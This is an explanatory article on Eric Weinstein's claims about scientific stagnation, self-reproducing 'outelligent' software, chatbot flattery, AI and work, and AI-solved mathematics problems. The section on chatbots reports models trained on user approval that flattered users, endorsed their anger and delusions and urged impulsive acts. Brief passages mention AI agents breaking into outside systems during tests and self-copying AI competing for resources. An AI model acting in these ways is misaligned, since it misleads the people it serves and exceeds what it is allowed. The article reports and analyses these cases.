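# Eric Weinstein on AGI, AI risk and scientific stagnation

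## Who is Eric Weinstein, and why does he say science has stalled?

Eric Weinstein (born 1965) is an American mathematician, investor and podcast host. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard in 1992 under Raoul Bott. His dissertation extended the self-dual Yang–Mills equations, which come from the physics of forces and are usually studied in four dimensions, to higher dimensions. He then worked in finance, joined the investor Peter Thiel in 2013 and became a managing director of Thiel Capital, a post he has since left. He coined the phrase "intellectual dark web" for a loose group of public figures who opposed left-wing identity politics. He has reached a large audience through his podcast, The Portal, which he launched in 2019, and through repeated appearances on The Joe Rogan Experience. Physicists know him mostly for Geometric Unity, his proposed theory of fundamental physics,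 which they have not accepted. He lectured on it at Oxford in 2013 and self-published a draft in 2021.

Weinstein has given his views on artificial intelligence in interviews, podcasts and posts on X from 2017 to 2026, rather than in a single text. They include his views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. His views are hard to follow without knowing his older claim that science and technology have advanced little since the early 1970s outside computing and a few other fields, and that physics is the worst case.

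### The stagnation thesis

Weinstein set out the claim with Thiel in the first episode of The Portal, which runs nearly three hours and was released on 17 July 2019. In The Portal Wiki's transcript, *1: Peter Thiel* (2019), he dates the break to about 1972–74 and calls it "really quite sharp". Thiel puts it between 1968 and 1973. Both exempt what Thiel calls the world of bits, meaning computers, software and the internet, and contrast it with a world of atoms that has barely progressed. Weinstein calls the iPhone "all that's left of your once limitless future" because it combines the semiconductor and communications revolutions, which both continued.

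To persuade doubters, Weinstein asks them to go into a room, take away all the screens, and say how they would know that the year is not 1973, leaving aside design. He thinks they would find few clues.

Weinstein's living-room test is a good measure of how much change a household can see, but a weaker measure of scientific progress. Much of what has changed since 1973 is outside the living room, including MRI scanners, drugs that turned HIV infection into a manageable illness, and cheap solar panels on the roof. Even inside the room, the LED lamp on the ceiling depends on semiconductor physics from the early 1990s. The test also leaves out the largest change by removing the screens. Weinstein does this openly, since he has already granted that computing is an exception, but it makes the test more an illustration of his thesis than evidence for it.

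Why would progress stop? Part of his answer in 2019 was about physics as an engine. Physics gave the world nuclear power, the semiconductor and the web, he argued, and physicists did much to found molecular biology. Then the discoveries stopped being usable. He takes quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, as his main example: physicists found them in 1968, they transformed the picture of matter, and no industry came of them. He puts colliding black holes in the same class, as finds too exotic to exploit. Biology, meanwhile, had not taken over. Researchers had the structure of DNA in 1953 and the genetic code a decade later, and he saw little gene therapy to show for it. (That last complaint has dated: regulators approved the first therapy based on CRISPR gene editing, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, in late 2023.)

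The rest of his answer concerns institutions. Weinstein says an organisation has "embedded growth obligations" when it can keep its promises to its members only by growing. A law firm hires associates who hope to become partners and hire associates of their own. A professor trains graduate students to become professors who will train graduate students. Weinstein gives no numbers, but suppose each professor trains ten students over a thirty-year career and all ten want a professorship. For all of them to get one, the number of posts would have to grow tenfold every thirty years, or about 8 per cent a year, indefinitely.

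When growth slows, such an institution can lower expectations or pretend that nothing has changed. Thiel thought universities could have adjusted by shortening doctorates and offering fewer places. Weinstein doubted it, because a university that was honest about its students' prospects would lose out to a dishonest one that traded on its prestige. So the pretence spreads, and he concludes that almost "all of our institutions are now pathological". In his view, the greatest threat to them is a clever insider who starts asking questions aloud. Thiel added that extreme specialisation makes this worse, because only string theorists can judge string theory, and they have an incentive to judge it favourably.

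This is a plausible account of why an institution might misreport its own health, but it doesn't explain why the growth ended. In 2019 Weinstein had not settled on an explanation. Thiel divided the possibilities into nature (the useful ideas ran out) and culture (the ideas were there, but a damaged culture failed to find them), and admitted to going back and forth between them. Weinstein said he could tell a decent story in which the problem was scientific, not man-made, then suggested that nature and culture might constantly influence each other.

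### What he blames

By August 2026, as a guest on All-In, a podcast that a group of technology investors host, he was naming causes, and they all fell on the side of culture. There were four:

- The Mansfield Amendment. In 1969 the US Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct link to a specific military function. Basic science lost a rich patron that had asked few questions.
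- Peer review, the practice of sending a paper to other specialists before a journal accepts it. Many journals made it routine only in the decades after the Second World War; *Nature* did so in 1973.
- Insecure academic jobs, which leave young researchers dependent on the approval of their seniors.
- The turn to string theory in 1983–84. String theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that one version of it escapes an anomaly, a clash between quantum mechanics and the symmetry on which a theory depends, and many of the ablest theorists moved into the field.

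Some of these explanations don't fit the dates. String theory took off a decade after the break that Weinstein describes, so it may have prolonged a stall but can't have started one. Peer review came too early. The *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, was already using referees in the 1930s, and in 1936 one of them caught an error in a paper in which Einstein and Nathan Rosen argued that gravitational waves do not exist. Physics had some of its best decades after that. The Mansfield Amendment fits the timing, but it was an American law that Congress loosened within about a year, and theorists in Europe and Japan haven't found the next fundamental theory either. Job insecurity fits the dates best, but under Weinstein's 2019 argument it would also be a result of growth ending, so it may be as much a symptom as a cause. Job insecurity and stagnation can reinforce each other.

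The list also leaves out an explanation he took seriously in 2019, that the stall comes from nature itself. By the mid-1970s physicists had the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity, and it has passed nearly every laboratory test since. Theorists expect the effects of a theory uniting it with gravity to show up clearly only at energies around a million billion times higher than the largest collider can reach. Without data to test it, theory tends to drift, regardless of who funds or referees it.

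In *Eric Weinstein*, an interview for the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas, Weinstein defends string theory against some of its critics. He objects there to its dominance, which he thinks has stifled criticism and alternative views and done catastrophic damage to theoretical physics.

### Is research getting less productive?

The best-known evidence for something like Weinstein's thesis comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple identity:

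growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Dividing the rate of improvement in a field by the research effort behind it shows what each unit of effort yields. The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Transistor density grew at a steady rate of about 35 per cent a year, while the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Each researcher therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate at the end of that period as at the start, a fall of roughly 7 per cent a year. Farming looks similar. Yields of the main US crops rose by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the whole US economy, research effort has grown by a factor of 20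 since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

These numbers support Weinstein less than they seem to. The most striking decline in research productivity is in computer chips, the field he exempts, and chips kept improving at the old rate throughout. The numbers show that progress takes more and more research effort, not that it stopped in 1973. They also don't identify a cause. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that holds growth back will look like a shortage of ideas. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on the dispute in the magazine *Asterisk*, gives the example of a run of excellent new seeds that farmers never buy. Crop yields would stay flat, and the plant breeders would look unproductive by this method.

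A rival study suggests that something like this has happened. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending rose, while firms' growth, after allowing for their patenting, fell. To check whether firms were now patenting trivial things, the economists also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. By Asterisk's account, firms were producing three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. The Asterisk essay attributes the fall in growth to markets in which productive firms take customers from unproductive ones less readily than they used to.

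If that is right, the problem arises at a much later stage than peer review and academic appointments. But patents are a commercial measure, and neither study provides evidence about fundamental physics, where researchers don't patent new laws of nature. Weinstein's claim about the wider economy therefore has some support, although the causes are disputed, but his claim about physics needs evidence from that field.

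### Physics since 1973

The usual counterexamples are the Higgs boson, which physicists at the European laboratory CERN announced in July 2012, and gravitational waves, which the LIGO detectors in the United States first picked up in September 2015 from two merging black holes. Weinstein can reply that both confirmed older theory, and that much is correct. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the particle in 1964, and Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. Neither discovery has given physicists a new fundamental theory or produced an industry.

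The reply allows for progress in experiment. LIGO measured a change in length far smaller than the width of a proton, which no one could have done in 1973. But the reply does not account for two discoveries from 1998. Astronomers measuring distant supernovae found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, when most had expected it to be slowing. Physicists in Japan found that neutrinos change type in flight, which means that they have mass, though the Standard Model of the 1970s had given them none. Weinstein could say that Einstein's equations had room for an accelerating universe as early as 1917, or that neither result has yet led to an accepted theory. Those points are fair, but he would then be claiming only that theorists have not found an accepted successor to the theories in place by the mid-1970s, which is narrower than a general stall in physics.

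Many people who dismiss the rest of his views would agree with that. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and has long criticised string theory, goes further. In *Epistemic Collapse at the WSJ*, Woit (2025) wrote that fundamental theory suffers from both a slowdown and "a sort of intellectual collapse". Leonard Susskind, one of string theory's founders, rejected the idea that progress has slowed. In remarks to the Wall Street Journal that a reader quoted under Woit's post, he pointed to advances in bringing general relativity and quantum mechanics together, though he granted that physicists should admit string theory's limits.

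### Geometric Unity and its critics

Weinstein also has a candidate for the missing theory, called Geometric Unity. It starts with four-dimensional spacetime and adds the ten numbers needed to describe the geometry at each point, to make a fourteen-dimensional space. Weinstein hopes that the known forces and particles will follow from the geometry of that larger space. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eric Weinstein* (2020) places the theory "at the center of his lifelong efforts".

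The theory's public debut went badly. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy invited Weinstein to lecture at Oxford in May 2013 and praised the theory in the Guardian before any paper or equations were available. Richard Easther, a cosmologist at the University of Auckland, responded in a blog post, *Trainwrecks I Have Seen* (2013), calling the claims "interesting if true" in a field where bold claims are common and often wrong. Weinstein released the draft eight years later and described it as a "work of entertainment". Vice's *Eric Weinstein Says He Solved the Universe's Mysteries. Scientists Disagree*, published the same month as the draft, quoted Easther as saying the theory had had "no visible impact" and looked "massively undercooked".

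Timothy Nguyen's criticism is more serious because it deals with the mathematics. Nguyen has a doctorate from MIT on a subject that overlaps with Weinstein's. In February 2021, he and a co-author released a response based on the recorded Oxford lecture. They argued that one of the theory's central operators is not well defined as Weinstein presents it, and that a quantum version would have an anomaly, the kind of defect whose absence made string theory so attractive in 1984. Nguyen told Vice that the gaps cast doubt on whether Geometric Unity is a well-defined theory, let alone a theory of everything.

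Weinstein generally answers his critics by saying that the field shuts out rivals without engaging with them, but Nguyen, who has the right training, did engage. According to a commenter under Woit's post, Weinstein declines to answer Nguyen's paper because its co-author uses a pseudonym. It is reasonable to dislike anonymity in a critic, but it doesn't affect whether an operator is well defined.

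In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal called this style of argument "conspiracy physics". The article, by the science writer Dan Kagan-Kans, described podcasters who tell millions of viewers that groupthink rules physics and silences dissent. Brane Space (2025), a blog that reproduced some of its passages, quotes the view that "resentment of scientific authority figures" is the main attraction. Woit was scathing about the article, which he thought ignored the real question of whether fundamental theory is in trouble and unfairly discredited serious critics by association. When a commenter brought up the dispute between Nguyen and Weinstein, Woit dismissed it as internet drama unrelated to what is going on in the field. Woit's own career is some evidence against the strong form of Weinstein's complaint, since he has attacked string theory for two decades from a post at a leading university.

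Geometric Unity gives Weinstein a personal stake in his claim that science has stalled. If gatekeepers have corrupted physics, then their rejection of his theory is weak evidence against it. The theory also becomes a leading example of what he calls the trash can corpus, the rejected ideas that he thinks AI might read. Worse, he can count the rejection as further proof of how closed physicists are, while their acceptance would have meant he was right about physics.

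In a similar, earlier episode, Weinstein and his wife, the economist Pia Malaney, applied gauge theory, a mathematical tool from physics, to the measurement of inflation. Nonzero's *Is Eric Weinstein a crackpot?* recounts the couple's story that the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson dismissed the work and that his hostility seriously damaged Malaney's career. Their account may be accurate, but it means Weinstein is partly generalising from his and his wife's experience when he describes a discipline uniting to protect itself.

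Weinstein's stake in his own theory doesn't make him wrong, and Woit is also developing a rival approach. But it affects which parts of Weinstein's argument a reader can take on trust. The slowdown in productivity growth and the lack of an accepted successor to the Standard Model are matters of record. The claim that physicists bury good rival theories relies heavily on Weinstein's word, and he has not answered the published mathematical objections to the rival he knows best, his own.

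## Why does he think software could outwit people without being intelligent?

Weinstein exempts computing from his stagnation thesis, but he was worried about where it was heading years before the chatbots of late 2022, at first because of jobs. Doctorow (2016), in *The Gimmick Economy*, drew attention to Weinstein's short essay on software and work for Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and other thinkers. In an interview with the video publisher Big Think, Weinstein explained his reasoning by dividing code into the part that runs once and the part that runs in loops. He said most jobs are loops too, because people train for an occupation and then repeat it, so software could take over any repetitive work. He mentioned programs that beat people at chess and Go, and programs that write sports reports from the scores alone. *Is Technology Killing Capitalism*, a summary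 of an interview that Malaney conducted for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), adds medical diagnosis to these examples.

None of these programs needed general intelligence, and Weinstein argued that a program could exploit people without any intelligence at all. He called this "artificial outelligence". In a post on X on 23 May 2017, preserved in The Portal Wiki's *Artificial Outelligence*, he defined it as an unintelligent computer system that evolves by "hijacking the minds it dupes". He had written an essay on the idea for John Brockman, the literary agent who ran Edge, and later said it was the only piece Brockman invited from him and then refused.

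### Programs that reproduce

He set out the argument in a second Big Think video and more fully in 2019 on Lex Fridman's podcast, which was then mainly about AI. It has five steps:

1. Evolution by selection needs variation within a population, inheritance, and differences in success. It doesn't need thought.
2. Software can have all three. A car has rough equivalents of a skeleton, a nervous system and a digestive system, but it can't make another car. A running program can start further programs, with a command that many computer languages call "spawn".
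3. Programs can therefore evolve.
4. In nature, evolution has produced organisms with no brain that exploit animals with one.
5. Evolving programs could come to exploit people in the same way, though nobody designed them to and the programs understand nothing.

The first step is standard biology. The second is weaker than he makes it sound, because a program that starts an exact copy of itself has inheritance but not the variation that evolution also needs. Most random changes to ordinary code break it. Fridman raised a related objection, that programmers rarely let software modify itself, and Weinstein replied that they could if they wanted to.

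An experiment from around 1990 supports him up to a point. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Ray started with a program 80 instructions long. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. So programs can evolve parasitism without anyone planning it. But Ray's programs ran only in a special machine language he had invented, in which a random change often left a working program.

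Fridman's objection is also weaker now. In June 2026, the software developer Armin Ronacher described how AI coding agents now rework programs in loops, trying a change, judging the result and repeating. He wrote that the signal driving the loop only has to be useful enough to start another round, not objective. These loops supply the variation Weinstein's argument needed, although the changes come from a capable AI model rather than chance.

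### The orchid and the mussel

Weinstein relies on two examples for the fourth step. The first is *Ophrys*, a group of orchids whose lowest petal resembles a female bee or wasp and whose scent imitates her pheromones. A male tries to mate with the flower and leaves with pollen stuck to him, which he delivers if another flower fools him. The orchid spreads its pollen without spending energy on nectar.

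Flowers that fool more males produce more seeds, so over many generations the petal comes to look like whatever a male will mistake for a female. The imitation only has to be good enough to fool his eyesight and sense of smell. Weinstein says that the plant uses the pollinator's brain, meaning that the insect judges the likeness and its mistakes determine which flowers reproduce.

*Lampsilis* mussels, which he places in the clear streams of Missouri, deceive bass in a similar way. The mussel has a fleshy flap that looks like a small fish and contains its larvae. When a bass bites, the larvae burst out and clamp onto its gills. They live there as parasites until they drop off, so the bass also carries them to new places. In April 2019, Weinstein wrote on X that the bass designs the false fish that the mussel uses against it.

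He describes both cases as arms races. As the targets get better at spotting the lure, only the better imitations survive. A male bee may learn to avoid a particular flower, but he can't warn other bees about orchids, whereas people publish warnings and write spam filters. But software can produce a new generation in seconds, much faster than orchids can.

### The scam letter

Weinstein's example of artificial outelligence, in the Fridman interview, is a program that sends letters like those in "Nigerian prince" frauds. Victims pay in Bitcoin, and the payments determine which parts of the letter the program keeps and which it varies or discards. He gave no figures, so the numbers here are invented, and they count replies instead of payments for simplicity.

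Suppose the program starts by sending equal numbers of two letters, A and B, and B draws twice as many replies per copy. In each round, the program copies each letter in proportion to the replies it drew in the previous round. If B's share is p, its replies are proportional to 2p and A's to 1 − p, so B's next share is 2p / (1 + p).

| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Copies of B for each A |
|---|---|---|---|
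| Start | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 32 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,024 |

After ten rounds, B outnumbers A by about 1,000 to 1. The program only has to count replies and doesn't need to understand what a letter or a victim is.

The process stalls once B has taken over. The average letter then draws twice as many replies as A did, and that average won't improve until a new version appears. A new letter that did 10 per cent better than B, starting as one copy in a thousand, would need 73 rounds to reach half the total. Somebody or something also has to write it, because changing characters at random would mostly produce gibberish.

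Weinstein anticipated this problem and compared it to the one the immune system faces. The immune system has to fight germs it has never encountered, and it does so by combining a small set of parts into a shape that fits almost anything. He said the nightmare version would be a parasitic program with a set of parts that flexible. In 2019 that was hard to do with persuasive prose. A large language model (LLM), an AI trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now rewrite a letter in a thousand fluent ways. Using one makes his scenario much easier to build, but it means giving up the claim that nothing in the system is intelligent.

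### How dangerous did he think it was?

Weinstein described such software as less dangerous than the word "nightmare" suggests, at least at first. In the Big Think video, which The Portal Wiki's *AI Can Now Self-Reproduce* dates to 22 May 2017, he said he saw no existential risk "in this framework". He thought his friends who feared that machine intelligence would be humanity's last invention probably didn't need to worry about this. It might even help as a "warning shot", an early and lesser trouble that persuaded people to put more effort into the problem of AGI.

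He didn't explain why the risk stops short of extinction. One possible reason is that a parasite depends on its hosts, so a program that lived off people's payments would do badly if it ruined them all. This is only a tendency, because selection has no foresight and parasites sometimes wipe out their host population.

By 2019 he sounded more alarmed. He told Fridman that artificial life was already here and terrifying in itself, and that he didn't like the idea of waiting for AGI. He also worried that talking about such programs might bring them into being. When Fridman mentioned that OpenAI was holding back a new text generator for fear of misuse, Weinstein said he was delighted, though he doubted anyone could hold the research back permanently. He wanted researchers to spend more time on what would happen if they succeeded.

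He also conceded in that interview that the line between a parasite and a partner isn't clear, and asked whether people are "infected" by their own mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and that descend from bacteria. This complicates the orchid comparison, since the orchid gives the bee nothing, while most software that competes for people's attention gives them something in return.

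### Could such a program survive without people?

Unlike an orchid, which lives on sunlight, water and soil, a program needs a computer and electricity that someone has to pay for. The spawn command doesn't supply these, since it normally starts another program on a machine the first one is already using. Weinstein's answer in 2017 was Bitcoin, which would let a program collect a reward from its victims. In principle, it could then rent more servers. The investor Elad Gil, in *AI safety technology vs species threats*, expects self-copying AI systems to compete for data centres and energy, with those that take the most leaving the most copies. His reasoning is sound if the programs can get those resources by themselves, but it is uncertain whether they can.

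Computer worms are the nearest thing to a test. In 1988 the Morris worm copied itself across much of the early internet without the permission of the machines' owners, and many others have done so since. Copying without permission is therefore realistic. Evolving without human help is less so, because people have written the overwhelming majority of new strains, and defenders close the holes that old ones used. A scam program would normally have an author too, who would rather keep the Bitcoin than let the program spend it on copies. Nine years after Weinstein said that he couldn't find anything missing from the equation, there is no well-known case of an ownerless scam program that pays its own costs and improves by selection. AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 make it easier to imagine a program stealing the computing power it needs, but those agents were highly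 capable, whereas Weinstein had in mind software that isn't intelligent.

### Chatbots that live on approval

Weinstein revived the idea on 5 March 2025, in a conversation with the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb on a show hosted by the physicist Brian Keating. According to The Portal Wiki's *Cracking Einstein UFOs Lead the Way*, this time he applied it to AI models. He imagined a model that is "basically just linear algebra". Because people reward it by praising it and punish it by switching to a rival, he said, it could evolve to exploit their weaknesses as the orchid does. Keating wondered whether 'Oumuamua, the interstellar object spotted in 2017, might be an outelligent device from another civilisation. Loeb thought it possible, and added that AI systems might one day seem to serve people without really doing so.

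Praising a chatbot doesn't in itself change the underlying model, but it can if the company collects the praise and trains on it. This happened seven weeks later, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

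OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the model. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. Three days after the release was complete, the company began switching back to the previous version. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

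This is good evidence for the core of Weinstein's idea. People's liking for agreement shaped the model, much as a bee's poor eyesight shapes a petal, although nobody at OpenAI set out to build a flatterer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy, the usual term for this behaviour, as tailoring responses "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators".

The likeness to natural selection is looser. During training, the model's responses vary and receive different scores, and each adjustment carries over into later versions, which is a kind of inheritance. But training changes one model directly instead of letting a population breed. OpenAI also chose what to reward and how heavily, which is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. In 2017 Weinstein had feared programs that people couldn't easily terminate, but OpenAI removed this one in about a day once it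 decided to.

Chatbot flattery goes beyond one bad update. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) reviews research in which chatbots endorsed users' views much more often than other people did. On a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, human commenters often said yes, while the models tended to sympathise and overlook the fault. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, discusses reports of chatbots that kept affirming users' increasingly delusional ideas even though those ideas frightened the users themselves.

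Two papers fit Weinstein's version less well. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* says larger models can be more prone to flattery than smaller ones, so the problem isn't specific to unintelligent programs. More intelligence may make for a better lure than the orchid's, which is fitted to the average male rather than to an individual. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which learns one person's values and weak spots could tailor its persuasion to that person and gradually change what they want.

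The other is that the targets do notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments from ChatGPT users who had spotted it and blamed the training, OpenAI's commercial motives or users themselves. But spotting it doesn't always put people off. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users who were attached to the old one protested that OpenAI decided to restore it for paying subscribers within days.

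## What does he say about AGI, language models and work?

Weinstein thinks AI will upend working life well before anyone builds AGI. In 2019 he complained to Fridman that people were waiting for AGI while evolving software was already a threat. In July 2025 he made the same complaint about language models and jobs on entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's podcast, The Diary of a CEO (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

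Bartlett said he worried about a "fast takeoff", in which AGI arrives and improves so quickly that people have no time to adjust, and many jobs that depend on intelligence disappear. Weinstein asked which jobs require intelligence. Bartlett said pretty much all of them, and Weinstein disagreed.

### "Two chatbots for the most part"

Weinstein argued that people run on habit whenever they can and use intelligence as a last resort. When Bartlett's assistant greeted him that day with "there he is, the man, the myth", Weinstein knew that "the legend" was coming. Small talk about being busy and having a trip coming up works the same way. He told Bartlett that the two of them were mostly chatbots too. He thought even worrying about AGI was scripted, because people hear others ask whether it is coming and whether they will survive it, and then ask the same questions.

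Tasks that people repeat leave a lot of data. Developers break the data into tokens, small units that a model handles as numbers, and train the model on them. The same method works whether the data is text, photographs, music or amino acids. Given enough tokens, the model learns to do the task. Since people spend most of their working day repeating themselves, Weinstein concludes that AI can transform the economy without ever becoming general.

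In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is by having people guess a text one letter at a time. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of information. Shannon estimated from the guesses that each actually carries about one bit, so English is mostly predictable, as Weinstein says. But a sentence of 100 letters still carries about 100 bits, which is enough to pick out one sentence from 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A doctor's report is useful because of the part the reader couldn't have guessed. Weinstein is right that much of what people say is routine, but it doesn't follow that the rest is easy.

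Weinstein also didn't answer Bartlett's worry about speed. If AI can do most jobs without being general, people should start preparing now. But a system that could improve itself quickly would leave them much less time to prepare, which is a reason to think about AGI as well.

### Proteins and the blues

Weinstein's main example of a change that didn't need AGI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A gene specifies a chain of amino acids, which he compared to a necklace with 20 kinds of bead. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could read these sequences decades before they could reliably predict the shapes, a problem AlphaFold 2 largely solved in 2020. AlphaFold 3, the version Weinstein mentioned, came out in 2024 and also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drugs. He suggested that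 such knowledge might let someone design proteins that attack only the cells of a chosen enemy, and he was frustrated that Bartlett had not heard of AlphaFold.

AlphaFold fits his theory well. It was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out, often after months or years of work on each one. It also compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. When two positions in the chain tend to change together, they are often touching in the folded protein.

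Weinstein said AI is limited because a system can't learn what has no analogue anywhere else. His example was orphan proteins, which he had just learned about and which have no known relatives. He contrasted them with the blues, which has been recorded so often that a model will pick up every variation on the standard 12-bar form, such as changing chord in the second bar or adding a note that creates tension in the fourth. But the model will struggle with music that "basically never happens".

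He was right about the protein program. In *Nature* in 2021, John Jumper and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. In 2022 Ratul Chowdhury and colleagues reduced the problem with a program that predicts a protein's shape from a single sequence. It had learned general regularities from millions of unrelated proteins, and it did better than AlphaFold 2 on orphan proteins, which have no known relatives. Those proteins still obey the same chemistry as the others, so cases with "no analogue anywhere" are rarer than the phrase suggests.

 

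### Proofs without examples

Famous open problems in mathematics should be hard for a system that learns from examples, because there is no solution to copy yet. In February 2026 mathematicians tested this with First Proof, a set of ten research questions they chose because the answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half within a week, with varying amounts of human help.

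Bigger results followed. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), an amateur, Liam Price, got a solution that spring by giving GPT-5.4 Pro the bare statement of a problem from the collection Paul Erdős left. In September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, and this achievement prompted Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine*. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had described the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as no closer to a solution. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

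In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Weinstein could answer that mathematics as a whole is a huge body of text, and that a new proof may combine old techniques much as a new blues song does. That is a fair defence, but it weakens his limit, because if a large literature on neighbouring problems counts as enough data, no one can use the limit to tell which unsolved problems are beyond AI.

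Mathematics also has an easy and reliable way to check answers, which most kinds of work lack. For example, the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, says that if a certain quantity computed from a set of polynomials is a nonzero constant, then another set of polynomials reverses their effect. To refute it, one needs polynomials that meet this condition but send two different points to the same place, and anyone with a computer can check that. Claude found a counterexample in July 2026. Others had verified it by the next morning in London, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed a computer to check it because it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software verifies every step.

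A checker can make up for missing examples in two ways. First, it can search many attempts for a correct answer. If a model has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Without a checker, the few correct answers would be lost among thousands of wrong ones. Second, developers can use the checker in training, rewarding attempts that pass to make similar reasoning more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already shown how far such training could go in chess in 2017. Starting with only the rules and no human games, it played millions of games against itself and overtook the leading chess program within hours.

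But a checker can't help a model that has no chance of success, and the checker needs a question to work on. Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar point after one of the company's earlier announcements, saying that its Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. No program can certify that a new branch is worth having. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed by the Jacobian result for a different reason. He told Mashable that a single counterexample is much less revealing than a proof, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. In the LessWrong count, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, which suggests that AI can do more than find counterexamples.

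Weinstein's limit therefore works better with a second condition. AI is weak where examples are scarce and checking is slow or expensive. Orphan proteins meet the second condition too, because confirming a predicted shape takes laboratory work. Much of what people call creativity may meet both, since it can take years to find out whether a new idea was good.

### When the person holds the machine back

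Weinstein also uses chess as a model for how people and AI will work together. His wife, Pia Malaney, speaks of a golden age of complementarity, when AI is an excellent tool but not yet good enough to take over. In chess this was the period when a person and a computer together could beat either one alone. Weinstein says the AI eventually gets good enough that the person is "just holding [it] back".

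The history of chess broadly supports him. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and began promoting matches between human–computer teams the following year. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The human contribution has since shrunk to almost nothing. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

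Mathematics may be changing in the same way. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes an April 2026 paper in which a Carnegie Mellon University team solved an open problem by combining its own ideas with AI-written code and automated checking. The team linked this to a "golden age" that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had predicted in 2000. Seven months later, Alpöge described guiding Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis until it "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that a general model, not tuned for mathematics, had produced one solution without human input.

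Weinstein adds that chess survived the arrival of computers that play better than people. Magnus Carlsen admits that his phone can beat him, yet people still want to watch him play Viswanathan Anand because they care about the human drama. This example is more reassuring for performers than for radiologists, whose patients mostly want the right diagnosis.

### Is every occupation over?

Weinstein told Bartlett that "every occupation that is named is over", listing dentists, radiologists, accountants and teachers. He said radiologists would be among the first to be replaced, since a scan is just more tokens to a model. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made the same forecast in 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists.

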